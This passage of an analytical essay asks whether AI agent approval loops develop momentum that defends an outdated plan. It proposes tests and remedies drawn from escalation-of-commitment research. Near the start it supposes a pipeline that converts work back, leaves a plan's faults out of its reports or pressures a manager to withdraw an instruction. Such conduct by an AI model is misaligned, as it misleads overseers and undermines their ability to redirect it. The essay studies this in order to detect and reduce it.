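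To pass the changed-goal test, the pipeline would have to do something that makes A's return more likely. It might convert modules back from B, leave A's faults out of its reports, or press the manager to withdraw the instruction. An honest report that B is failing wouldn't count, because an evaluator with no attachment to A would write the same report.

None of the experiments on persistence in language models tested for this behaviour, and goal drift makes it less likely. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its intended goal as interactions accumulate, as a common failure. An agent that loses track of its present goal is unlikely to reliably defend the previous one. Drift could still take a pipeline away from the company's goal and towards one of the pipeline's own subgoals.

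### When a means becomes an end

Plan A began as a means of leaving the old system. Suppose a free update now makes the old system safe to keep, so that design A is worth nothing and the company can simply stop. After x units of spending, the biased evaluator's score for finishing A is

−(10 − x) + 0.3x = 1.3x − 10,

which is above zero once x exceeds about 7.7. From then on, the evaluator would pay to finish something useless. An unbiased evaluator would stop at any point before completion.

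So 7.7 units of funding is enough to turn this means into an end for the biased evaluator, at least in the sense that the evaluator will approve the work for no further purpose. That is still less than an intention. Michael Bratman holds that an intention stays in place by default until there is a reason to reconsider it, and that it leads a person to form further intentions about how to carry it out. Sunk-cost bias gives the evaluator the first feature, but something else in the pipeline has to supply the second.

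A means can also become an end through careless note-taking. Suppose the original goal was to leave the old system, but a summary written after the third cycle lists the goal as "finish the migration to design A", and every later session starts from that summary. Language models are good at finding ways to reach a stated goal, so this pipeline could easily pass the blocked-route test. But the last step of the argument would be false, because every component that read the summary would have picked up the goal from it. Someone could also remove the goal by correcting one line of the summary.

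An evaluation that measured only persistence would miss this substitution. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol with separate ratings for whether a system has a stable purpose and how long it maintains its goals. A pipeline could do well on both while pursuing a goal the company never chose.

### When the order of votes decides the result

There is another argument for treating a pipeline as something with a mind of its own, and it starts from consistency. Companies usually want new decisions to fit with old ones. Suppose three AI evaluators vote on these propositions about design A:

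- p: Design A is reliable enough for payments.
- If p, then q: If design A is reliable enough for payments, the company should convert the payment module next.
- q: The company should convert the payment module next.

| | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each evaluator's are consistent. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (Christian List, 2009) gives an example with the same structure, in which a government must decide whether it can afford a deficit and whether to spend more on health care.

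Suppose that every decision binds the later ones. If the evaluators vote on q last, they have already accepted two propositions that imply it, so the company converts the payment module even though two of the three evaluators think it shouldn't. If they vote on q first or second, they reject it, and must then reject either p or the conditional, whichever comes last, even though a majority supports it. Two of the six possible orders lead to conversion.

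A proposal to convert the module would fail if it came first but is certain to pass once the other two votes are on record. Its momentum is therefore 100 percentage points, even though nobody has given any weight to money already spent. Some of that momentum may be justified. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) mentions precedent, credibility and the cost of reversal as reasons to let earlier decisions prevail. If other teams have built on the earlier votes, overturning them would disrupt that work. If nobody has, the prospects are the same as before the votes, and the momentum is unjustified.

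List proves that this kind of process can reach opposite conclusions in different orders if and only if the judgments that enter it are inconsistent. Changing the order therefore can't reverse the conclusions of a single consistent evaluator, but it may reverse those of a group, even if all its members are consistent. No rule can guarantee a result that doesn't depend on the order if it combines votes one proposition at a time, gives every member equal weight, allows any consistent set of views and settles every question.

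This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. In a pipeline, that may be a planning model that happens to raise technical questions before asking whether the work is worth doing. Using one language model as the evaluator helps only if its judgments are consistent with one another, since *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the same analysis to a single agent.

Requiring a majority of more than two thirds would remove the inconsistency. With three evaluators, that means unanimity, so none of the three propositions would pass. This stalemate helps the incumbent plan if the pipeline continues by default.

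### Consistency and minds

List points out that we can describe a group's judgments this way without assuming that groups have minds. *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), argues that some groups do. A group with a common purpose accumulates judgments and eventually faces a question that its past judgments already answer. It can follow its members' current views and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule them. A group that kept contradicting itself would be ineffective and lose respect, so most groups with a purpose choose consistency. Pettit thinks such a group forms its own judgments and intentions and keeps them in the rational order that people expect of a mind.

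In one of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the money, but each condition still has the support of two workers. If they vote on each condition and let the results decide, they give up a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep. An approval loop could likewise adopt a plan that all its evaluators would reject.

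Pettit's argument supports the idea that a pipeline can reach a decision that no component favours. It doesn't show that a pipeline can acquire a purpose in the same way, because it begins with groups that already have one. Shared purpose and consistency are separate conditions in his account, so we can't use it to derive purpose from consistency.

A pipeline starts with a purpose, which is the goal in its prompt. If Pettit is right, a pipeline that kept its judgments consistent might count as a subject that pursues the company's goal. But such a subject ought to drop plan A when A no longer serves that goal, and Pettit allows groups to revise earlier commitments as long as they don't do so every time a conflict arises. Strong unjustified momentum would therefore be evidence that the pipeline doesn't have a mind in Pettit's sense.

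### Do open agencies defend their goals?

Drexler expects that planning models won't defend their goals, because they receive those goals as prompts. *The Resource Frame*, which Drexler revised in January 2026, adds that evolution selected whole organisms that survived, while developers select AI systems for their usefulness. Knowledge and skills can carry over from one task to the next without a continuing self that tries to survive. Drexler accepts that some systems may still pursue goals of their own. This "contingent agency" can result from training on human behaviour or from an architecture that maintains goals over time.

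An approval loop might be that kind of architecture. The discussion in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, whose title states a view opposed to Drexler's, includes a similar concession that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt, or the software around the model, tries to give them some. Few companies would build an approval loop for that purpose, but its record could still give the model such preferences.

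A reader of Drexler's original post objected that having many parts doesn't make a system easy to redirect. The goals of corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, for example, can be very hard to change. The reader added that a system can drift in an unwelcome direction even if every component behaves well. Another commenter worried about the pressure to secure a larger budget. Someone replied that people would see a component's deception in the logs and stop using it. That is a fair answer about dishonest components, but a loop can lock in a direction even when every component is honest.

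The reader's examples show that separating the roles isn't enough to make goals replaceable, but they are weaker evidence that a pipeline would defend a goal. Managers and officials can lose income or status when a programme closes, and evolution shaped ants to serve their colony. It is unclear how much resistance would remain in a pipeline without such stakes, beyond the cost and delay of changing course.

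Selection within the loop might replace those stakes. *The Resource Frame* rests on the principle that "what selects determines what survives", and repeated approval selects among plans. A plan should survive more reviews if it happens to put its heaviest spending first, make other teams dependent on it, or measure success by a figure that is sure to improve. If the planning models copy the surviving plans, later proposals will tend to have the same features, until most plans are hard to cancel even though no component intended this. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the models copying those particular features. Selection would also protect whatever was hardest to cancel, which might not be design A.

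Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on critics, because anyone who claims that sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent has to show this for every design, while Drexler needs only one design that people can keep steering. That is a good reply to the universal claim, but the reader made a narrower one. They said that an open structure doesn't guarantee easily changed goals, and that people should examine each architecture in detail. A company likewise needs to examine its own pipeline, which may not be steerable even if another design is.

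To defend Drexler's position for a particular pipeline, someone would have to let it renew plan A for many cycles and then change the goal. With the old record still in place, the pipeline should switch to plan B about as quickly as an unbiased evaluator would, given the actual drawbacks of switching. If people have to erase the record first, a new prompt isn't enough to replace the goal.

Inertia can explain why a pipeline is slow to change direction, so slowness alone doesn't show that the pipeline has its own purpose. Showing that would require a pipeline that takes new routes to A when a fair comparison favours B, and that acts to restore A after the instruction changes. Simpler causes would also have to be ruled out, such as a manager who still prefers A or an old summary that still lists A as the goal. If the resistance ended when someone corrected the summary, the goal would have been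 a replaceable prompt, as Drexler expected.

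## Testing an approval loop for momentum and reducing it

A company can measure its evaluator's momentum by having it judge the same plan several times, each time with a different history attached. This is hard to do with people because a manager who has read one history can't forget it before judging the plan again. Each version has to go to a different group, and a company would need about 470 managers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 78 and 70 percent approval. A language model starts each session with no memory of the last, so the same model can judge every version of every plan for the price of the extra calls.

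### Three versions of the same plan

For each plan, the company writes a sheet that sets out the current state of the work, the remaining cost, the expected benefit, the alternative, and all the evidence relevant to them. The evaluator receives this sheet in three separate sessions: one with the plan's real history, including earlier approvals and the amounts spent; one with a neutral history of the same length and format about unrelated work; and one with no history. The neutral version comes from Xiao and Yu.

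If R, N and O are the approval rates with the real history, the neutral history and no history, then

R − O = (R − N) + (N − O).

The left side is the unjustified momentum, since the prospects and the evidence are the same in every version. R − N is the part due to the content of the history, and N − O is the part due to its length.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 plans, and the evaluator approves 78 percent of them with the real history, 70 percent with the neutral history and 72 percent with no history. Unjustified momentum is then 6 percentage points, because the history's content adds 8 points and its length subtracts 2. The 8-point effect better indicates how much the record favours plan A over plan B, because in the loop the evaluator sees the long record when judging both plans.

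Since the evaluator judged each plan in every version, the company can count the plans on which the content of the history changed the decision:

| | Approves with neutral history | Rejects with neutral history |
|---|---|---|
| Approves with real history | 650 | 130 |
| Rejects with real history | 50 | 170 |

The difference is (130 − 50)/1,000, or 8 points. Its standard error depends mainly on the 180 plans that received different decisions:

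√(130 + 50 − (130 − 50)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0132.

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 5.4 to 10.6 points. With only 100 plans and the same proportions, it would run from −0.2 to 16.2 points, so the company couldn't rule out that the history had no effect. Asking about each of those 100 plans ten times wouldn't make up for the small sample, because ten answers about one plan are not ten independent results. Asking repeatedly does help show how many of the 180 changes were only the model's ordinary variation.

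The choice of plans matters as much as their number. An evaluator will probably approve an excellent plan and reject a terrible one regardless of their history, so the test needs close cases, preferably some with a known right answer. The two-plan example provides two: after 4 units of spending, B is better by 1 unit, and after 6 units, A is better by 1. Approving A in the first case is escalation, and rejecting it in the second is quitting too early. The test needs both cases, because an evaluator that rejected every old plan would pass the first. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, describe both errors as potentially costly and note that research has concentrated on escalation.

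The sheet is the hardest part to get right. If it leaves out something useful that the history contains, the evaluator may have a good reason to answer differently. The company can check for this by asking for a forecast of the remaining cost in each version. If the forecasts differ, either the sheet is incomplete or the history has biased the forecast. The company can later compare the forecasts with the actual costs to see which were more accurate.

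### What the test misses

The test holds a plan's prospects constant, so it can't detect how earlier approvals changed them. If five cycles of work on design A have produced good tools for A and none for B, the sheet will show a lower cost for A, and the evaluator will be right to prefer it. The test also doesn't cover the other components. An evaluator with no momentum will still renew A every time if the planning models propose nothing else. The company can give the planning models the same three histories and count how many of their proposals continue A. The manager who makes the final decision is harder to test because this kind of test is hard to run on people.

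A broader test would copy the whole pipeline, choose each copy's first plan at random, and let the copies run. Suppose plans A and B start out equally good. Of 50 copies that start on A, 45 are still on it after ten cycles, while 10 of the 50 that start on B have moved to A. Approving A first instead of B has raised the chance of ending on A from 20 to 90 percent. Some of that difference is justified, because each copy has made progress on its first plan. But if the matched-history test showed only a small effect, a difference this large would suggest that the momentum comes from the tools, the proposals or the work already done rather than the evaluator's judgement. The broader test costs far more to run because the agents have to do the work. A simulated project also has no customers or other teams depending on it, so the test would miss any momentum they add.

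### Rules that end a plan

A stopping rule, fixed before the results arrive, specifies which result will end the plan. It works by moving the decision to a time when nobody has spent anything or has a failure to explain. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments that compared five decision aids for senior executives deciding whether to withdraw failing products. Neither better information nor a stopping rule that the executives wrote themselves at launch did much to reduce their bias towards continuing. A predetermined rule worked better, and a new decision maker slightly better still, but none of the aids removed the bias completely.

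Self-written rules are weak, possibly because people who believe in a product set conditions it can hardly fail. So in a pipeline, the model that proposed plan A shouldn't write the rule for ending it, and a simple program should check whether the condition holds.

The rule should be based on the remaining cost, not the total spent. In the two-plan example, finishing A is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5 units, so the rule could set that as the limit for renewal. A cap on total spending could cancel a plan that was nearly finished, as a mental budget can. Even a good rule can go out of date. If B's cost rises from 7 units to 9, A is worth finishing for anything below 7 units. The rule should therefore state its assumptions, and the plan should be reviewed again if they change.

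It may also help to present the first decision as buying an option, with a later event that will show whether to continue. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found that people who received the initial information in this format treated later bad news as more negative and more important, and escalated less. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of self-written stopping rules, unless the format helped the executives in a way that writing their own rule did not. A company could use the matched-history test to try both the option format and self-written stopping rules on its evaluator.

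### Budgets that expire and the wording of the form

If a budget expires after every cycle, the plan ends unless someone renews it. This protects against plans that continue because nobody looks at them. However, it adds a review to every cycle, and if someone forgets to renew the budget, work could stop and leave a half-converted program unable to run. A small permanent budget for keeping the service going would reduce that risk.

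There is some evidence that the renewal form itself can encourage escalation. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, adapted the radar-blank plane scenario so that the project had spent half its $10 million budget when a rival launched a better product. In one version, the project would close unless the manager took action to authorise the next budget. In the other, the company had already set aside the whole budget, and the project would continue unless the manager took action to stop it.

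People were more willing to continue when continuing was the action than when stopping was. The combined effect across four experiments was *d* = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). In the last experiment, after participants had thought about how they would feel if the project succeeded or failed, their average willingness to continue was 54 out of 100 when continuing was the action and 44 when stopping was. Feldman and Wong attribute the effect to a desire to do something, whatever it is, after bad news. All four experiments used the same scenario, so the effect may be different in others, and none of them tested language models.

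An expiring budget means that someone must act to continue a project, which could encourage the continuation it is meant to prevent. It may still be better than a standing budget. Suppose that the two ratings were probabilities, and that a project with a standing budget always continues when nobody reviews it. With an expiring budget, the project would continue 54 percent of the time. With a standing budget and a review in a fraction q of cycles, it would continue 1 − 0.56q of the time, which is lower than 54 percent only if more than about 82 percent of cycles are reviewed.

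A company may be able to avoid the problem by rewording its approval form, while still letting the budget expire if nobody replies. Two of the experiments included a version that asked about proceeding or stopping without calling either one an action. Willingness to continue in that version was only about 3 points higher than when stopping was the action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An approval form could similarly ask which plan should receive the next budget and offer A, B and "none" as answers.

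The number of lines a form gives each plan may also affect escalation. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017) describes research by Jessica Kwong and Kin Fai Ellick Wong on how dividing the options differently can reduce or exaggerate escalation. For example, investors might see one broad category, such as electronic products, or the separate products within it. A form that lists three variants of A but only one line for "other designs" could favor A regardless of its merits.

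### Changing the reviewer or what the reviewer answers for

A new reviewer has no earlier decision to defend but can still escalate, either because they already liked the plan or, as Gunia and colleagues found, because they feel connected to the person who chose it. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) also concluded in *Stuck in the Past* that managers can persist with a failing product even if they took no part in the first decision.

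*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) tested the remedy on 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm. In the scenario, the firm had authorised $100,000 to win a large sale and had spent $60,000 when a competitor seemed likely to win. Participants could stop, or spend the other $40,000 on a 20 percent chance of getting the full $100,000 back, a bad bet with an expected return of $20,000. Some read that they had authorised the money, and others that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the original decision as either good or poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

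| Who authorised the money | Described as good judgement | Described as poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Across both descriptions, 50 percent of those who had authorised the money continued, compared with 45 percent of those who had inherited the decision, so replacing the manager would have made little difference on average. The way the scenario described the manager's own decision mattered more. Staw and Ross had advised companies to reassure managers that a failed decision had been reasonable, so that they would feel free to drop it, but here the reassured managers were the most likely to continue.

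The reassuring description also presented stopping as saving $40,000, while the critical one presented it as accepting a loss of $60,000, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Barton and colleagues suggest keeping the original managers and describing disappointing results critically. One imaginary decision at one firm is weak support for that advice, and blame can also lead people to hide bad news, as the Argentine loan officers did when it would have hurt their careers. A safer course for an AI evaluator is to report the results in the record without judging whoever approved the plan.

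Venture capital offers some evidence from real investments. Young companies usually raise money in several rounds, and sometimes only the existing investors take part. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) found that companies were more likely to fail after such rounds, and that the investors earned less for each dollar they put in. The existing investors may have escalated their commitment, or outsiders may have recognised weak companies and stayed away. Either way, outsiders' unwillingness to invest was a useful warning. A company could get a similar warning by asking a separately developed model whether it would fund plan A from its present state, without telling it who had funded the plan before.

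*Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* argues that outside oversight and divided responsibility need substantial resources and have other adverse effects. An AI reviewer needs far fewer resources than a second manager, but someone still has to resolve its disagreements with the first evaluator. If the manager always sides with the evaluator that favours the incumbent, the second opinion won't reduce momentum.

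Another idea is to keep the reviewer but judge them on how they decide rather than how the plan turns out. Someone who answers for the outcome has a reason to keep approving a failing plan in the hope that it recovers, while someone who answers for the process can stop it without penalty. In experiments by Simonson and Staw (1992), accountability for the decision process reduced escalation, and accountability for the outcome tended to increase it. The result became standard advice, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) couldn't reproduce it. They first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and found neither effect. They then strengthened the accountability, used a larger sample, and again found neither. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study.

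A company still has reasons to judge an AI evaluator by its process. A plan can fail through bad luck even when approving it was sound, and a plan that the evaluator wrongly cancels never produces an outcome to judge. But an evaluator can write a careful justification for a decision it would have made anyway, so a company that only reads the reasoning may reward good writing. Forecasts are easier to check. If the evaluator predicts that the next group of modules will cost 2 units, the company will know within one cycle whether it was right.

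### Somewhere else for the money to go

Funding an alternative in each cycle lets the company learn about it. In the earlier example, the evaluator required a 90 percent chance of staying within budget and rejected B because its uncertain cost gave it only an 84 percent chance. A trial that left B's estimated cost unchanged but reduced its standard deviation from 3 to 2.3 would raise that chance to just above 90 percent.

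In *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, Klingebiel and Rammer (2021) found that firms that drop some projects during development run more projects, and more varied ones, than firms that don't. Firms that drop projects also tend to have dedicated portfolio managers, allocate resources in sequence and reward efficient abandonment. Having other projects probably makes it easier to move people and money, and makes it more obvious what the firm gives up by continuing a weak one. The comparison doesn't show that these practices cause firms to drop bad projects, since a firm may adopt them because it is already good at stopping projects.

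Funding a full alternative in every cycle would be wasteful. Once the company has spent 8 units on A, A's future net value is 7 and B's is 4, so a trial of B is useful only if it might raise B's value by more than 3 units. The company should fund the trial while its result could still change the decision, and end it when that is no longer likely.

Smaller steps also keep alternatives open. If the company approves 6 units for plan A at once, then by the next review A will be worth finishing. If it approves only 2 units, A is worth 1 at the next review and B is still worth 4, so the company can correct its mistake by switching to B, losing only the 2 units. The benefit is greater if the company can reverse the step, for example by keeping the old version of each module until the new one is known to work.

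Many firms develop products this way, in stages with a review or "gate" after each. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied why projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson escalated despite such a process. In the early stages, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly disprove a business case. Later, people could have learned more, but they were concentrating on completion and didn't update the case. When someone did revise it downwards, the extra attention from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same three patterns. The third suggests that a stopping rule may not work if it only refers a failing plan to senior managers, because they may rescue it.

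*Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation* (2020), which uses data on 2,790 German firms, argues that the effects of staging depend on how much money a firm has. Ample resources make managers overoptimistic and give them more discretion, which makes it harder to move resources out of weak projects. A pipeline could have a similar problem if its agents cost so little to run that there never seems to be a reason to refuse another cycle.

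Steps can also be too small. *Get Fat Fast* considers software projects in which managers underestimate the work and overestimate how quickly they can assemble a team. A low initial investment then creates severe schedule pressure, people leave, and a project that could have succeeded may fail its review. AI agents don't leave projects this way, but a plan that needs a lot of set-up work can still look bad after a small first step. If building the conversion tool for B takes 2 units and the trial budget is 1, the trial will end with no converted modules and reveal little about B.

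### How Denver got its baggage moving

The baggage system at Denver International Airport shows how an alternative can help an organisation withdraw. The airport covers 53 square miles, and by 1992 its planners had realised that moving luggage across it would be critical. The project hired BAE Automated Systems to build a computer-controlled system for the whole airport, but the system fell short of its planners' hopes. In August 1994, Denver's mayor, Wellington Webb, ordered a lower-technology backup, according to a newspaper report cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. The airport opened in 1995, a year and a half late and at three times its original budget (Zulkey, 2023, *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*).

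Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-escalating Information Technology Projects*, divide the withdrawal into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the existing course, searching for another, and carrying out an exit strategy. An approval loop can easily skip the second and third. For example, a monitor reports that plan A is failing, the evaluator asks for a better version of plan A, and nobody questions the design or looks for a different one.

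Montealegre and Keil count a major change of direction as de-escalation, even without complete abandonment. This fits Denver, where nobody had to declare the automated system worthless before ordering a backup. A pipeline could similarly convert the next few modules to design B and leave the existing ones on A, provided running both designs isn't too burdensome. But the four phases come from the Denver case, so the case isn't evidence that following them would have ended the project sooner or that they would work elsewhere.

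### What a reviewer should remember

The simplest remedy would be to show the reviewer only future costs and benefits. A reviewer who doesn't know what the company has spent can't count that spending in A's favor. There is little direct evidence that this works for approval decisions, though agents in the experiments changed course more readily when their history contained no dead end.

Removing the history altogether would discard useful information. Suppose a module's failure has ten possible causes and only one is real. On average, an agent that remembers which causes it has ruled out needs 5.5 attempts to find the real one, while an agent that forgets after every attempt and picks at random needs ten. The history may also include lessons about plan B. For example, the company may have tried something similar two years ago and found that it couldn't handle payments.

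Without a history, the loop might also switch constantly and finish nothing. Suppose each plan needs five uninterrupted cycles, and a switch wastes the work so far. If the two plans look equally good and the evaluator picks between them at random in each cycle, the company will need 31 cycles on average to finish one of them. If the evaluator stays with the current plan 90 percent of the time, the company will need about 6. The evaluator doesn't need to know past spending to get most of this protection against switching. If it knows that plan A needs only two more cycles and plan B needs all five, it has a good reason to stay with A.

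The reviewer therefore needs the state of the work and the lessons from it, but not the story of who approved it and how much they spent. In the migration, the company could divide the record like this:

| In the record | What the reviewer sees before deciding |
|---|---|
| Converted modules and their test results | All of it |
| Remaining cost of A and B, and the cost of switching | All of it |
| What each module cost | The ratio of actual to estimated cost, to correct the forecast |
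| Failed attempts | The cause of each failure, and whether it would also affect B |
| Promises to customers | What the company promised, to whom and by when |
| The limit on failing tests, and exceptions to it | The original limit and the reason for each exception |
| The goal | The original wording, "move the program off the old system" |
| Total spending and the number of earlier approvals | Nothing |
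| Who proposed or supported each plan | Nothing |

After 4 units of spending, the reviewer would read that finishing A costs 6 units and brings in 9, while B costs 7 and brings in 11. The reviewer should choose B, which nets 4 units to A's 3. Even the biased evaluator should now choose B, because the sheet omits the past spending for which it would credit A.

The company may have left something important off the sheet, so the reviewer could open the full record after making a provisional decision. To change that decision, the reviewer would have to name a fact that affects future costs, benefits or promises, and someone would add that fact to the next sheet. This requires a second reading, and a determined reviewer could probably find a fact to justify returning to A. If most changes favour the incumbent, the company should check whether the facts cited are new.

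Even when the total is hidden, a reviewer who sees that half of a large program already runs on design A can guess that the work cost a lot, and one who hates waste may be influenced by that guess. The company can measure the remaining effect by giving its evaluator the same half-converted program with different explanations, saying in one case that the company paid for the conversion and in the other that it received the work as a gift.
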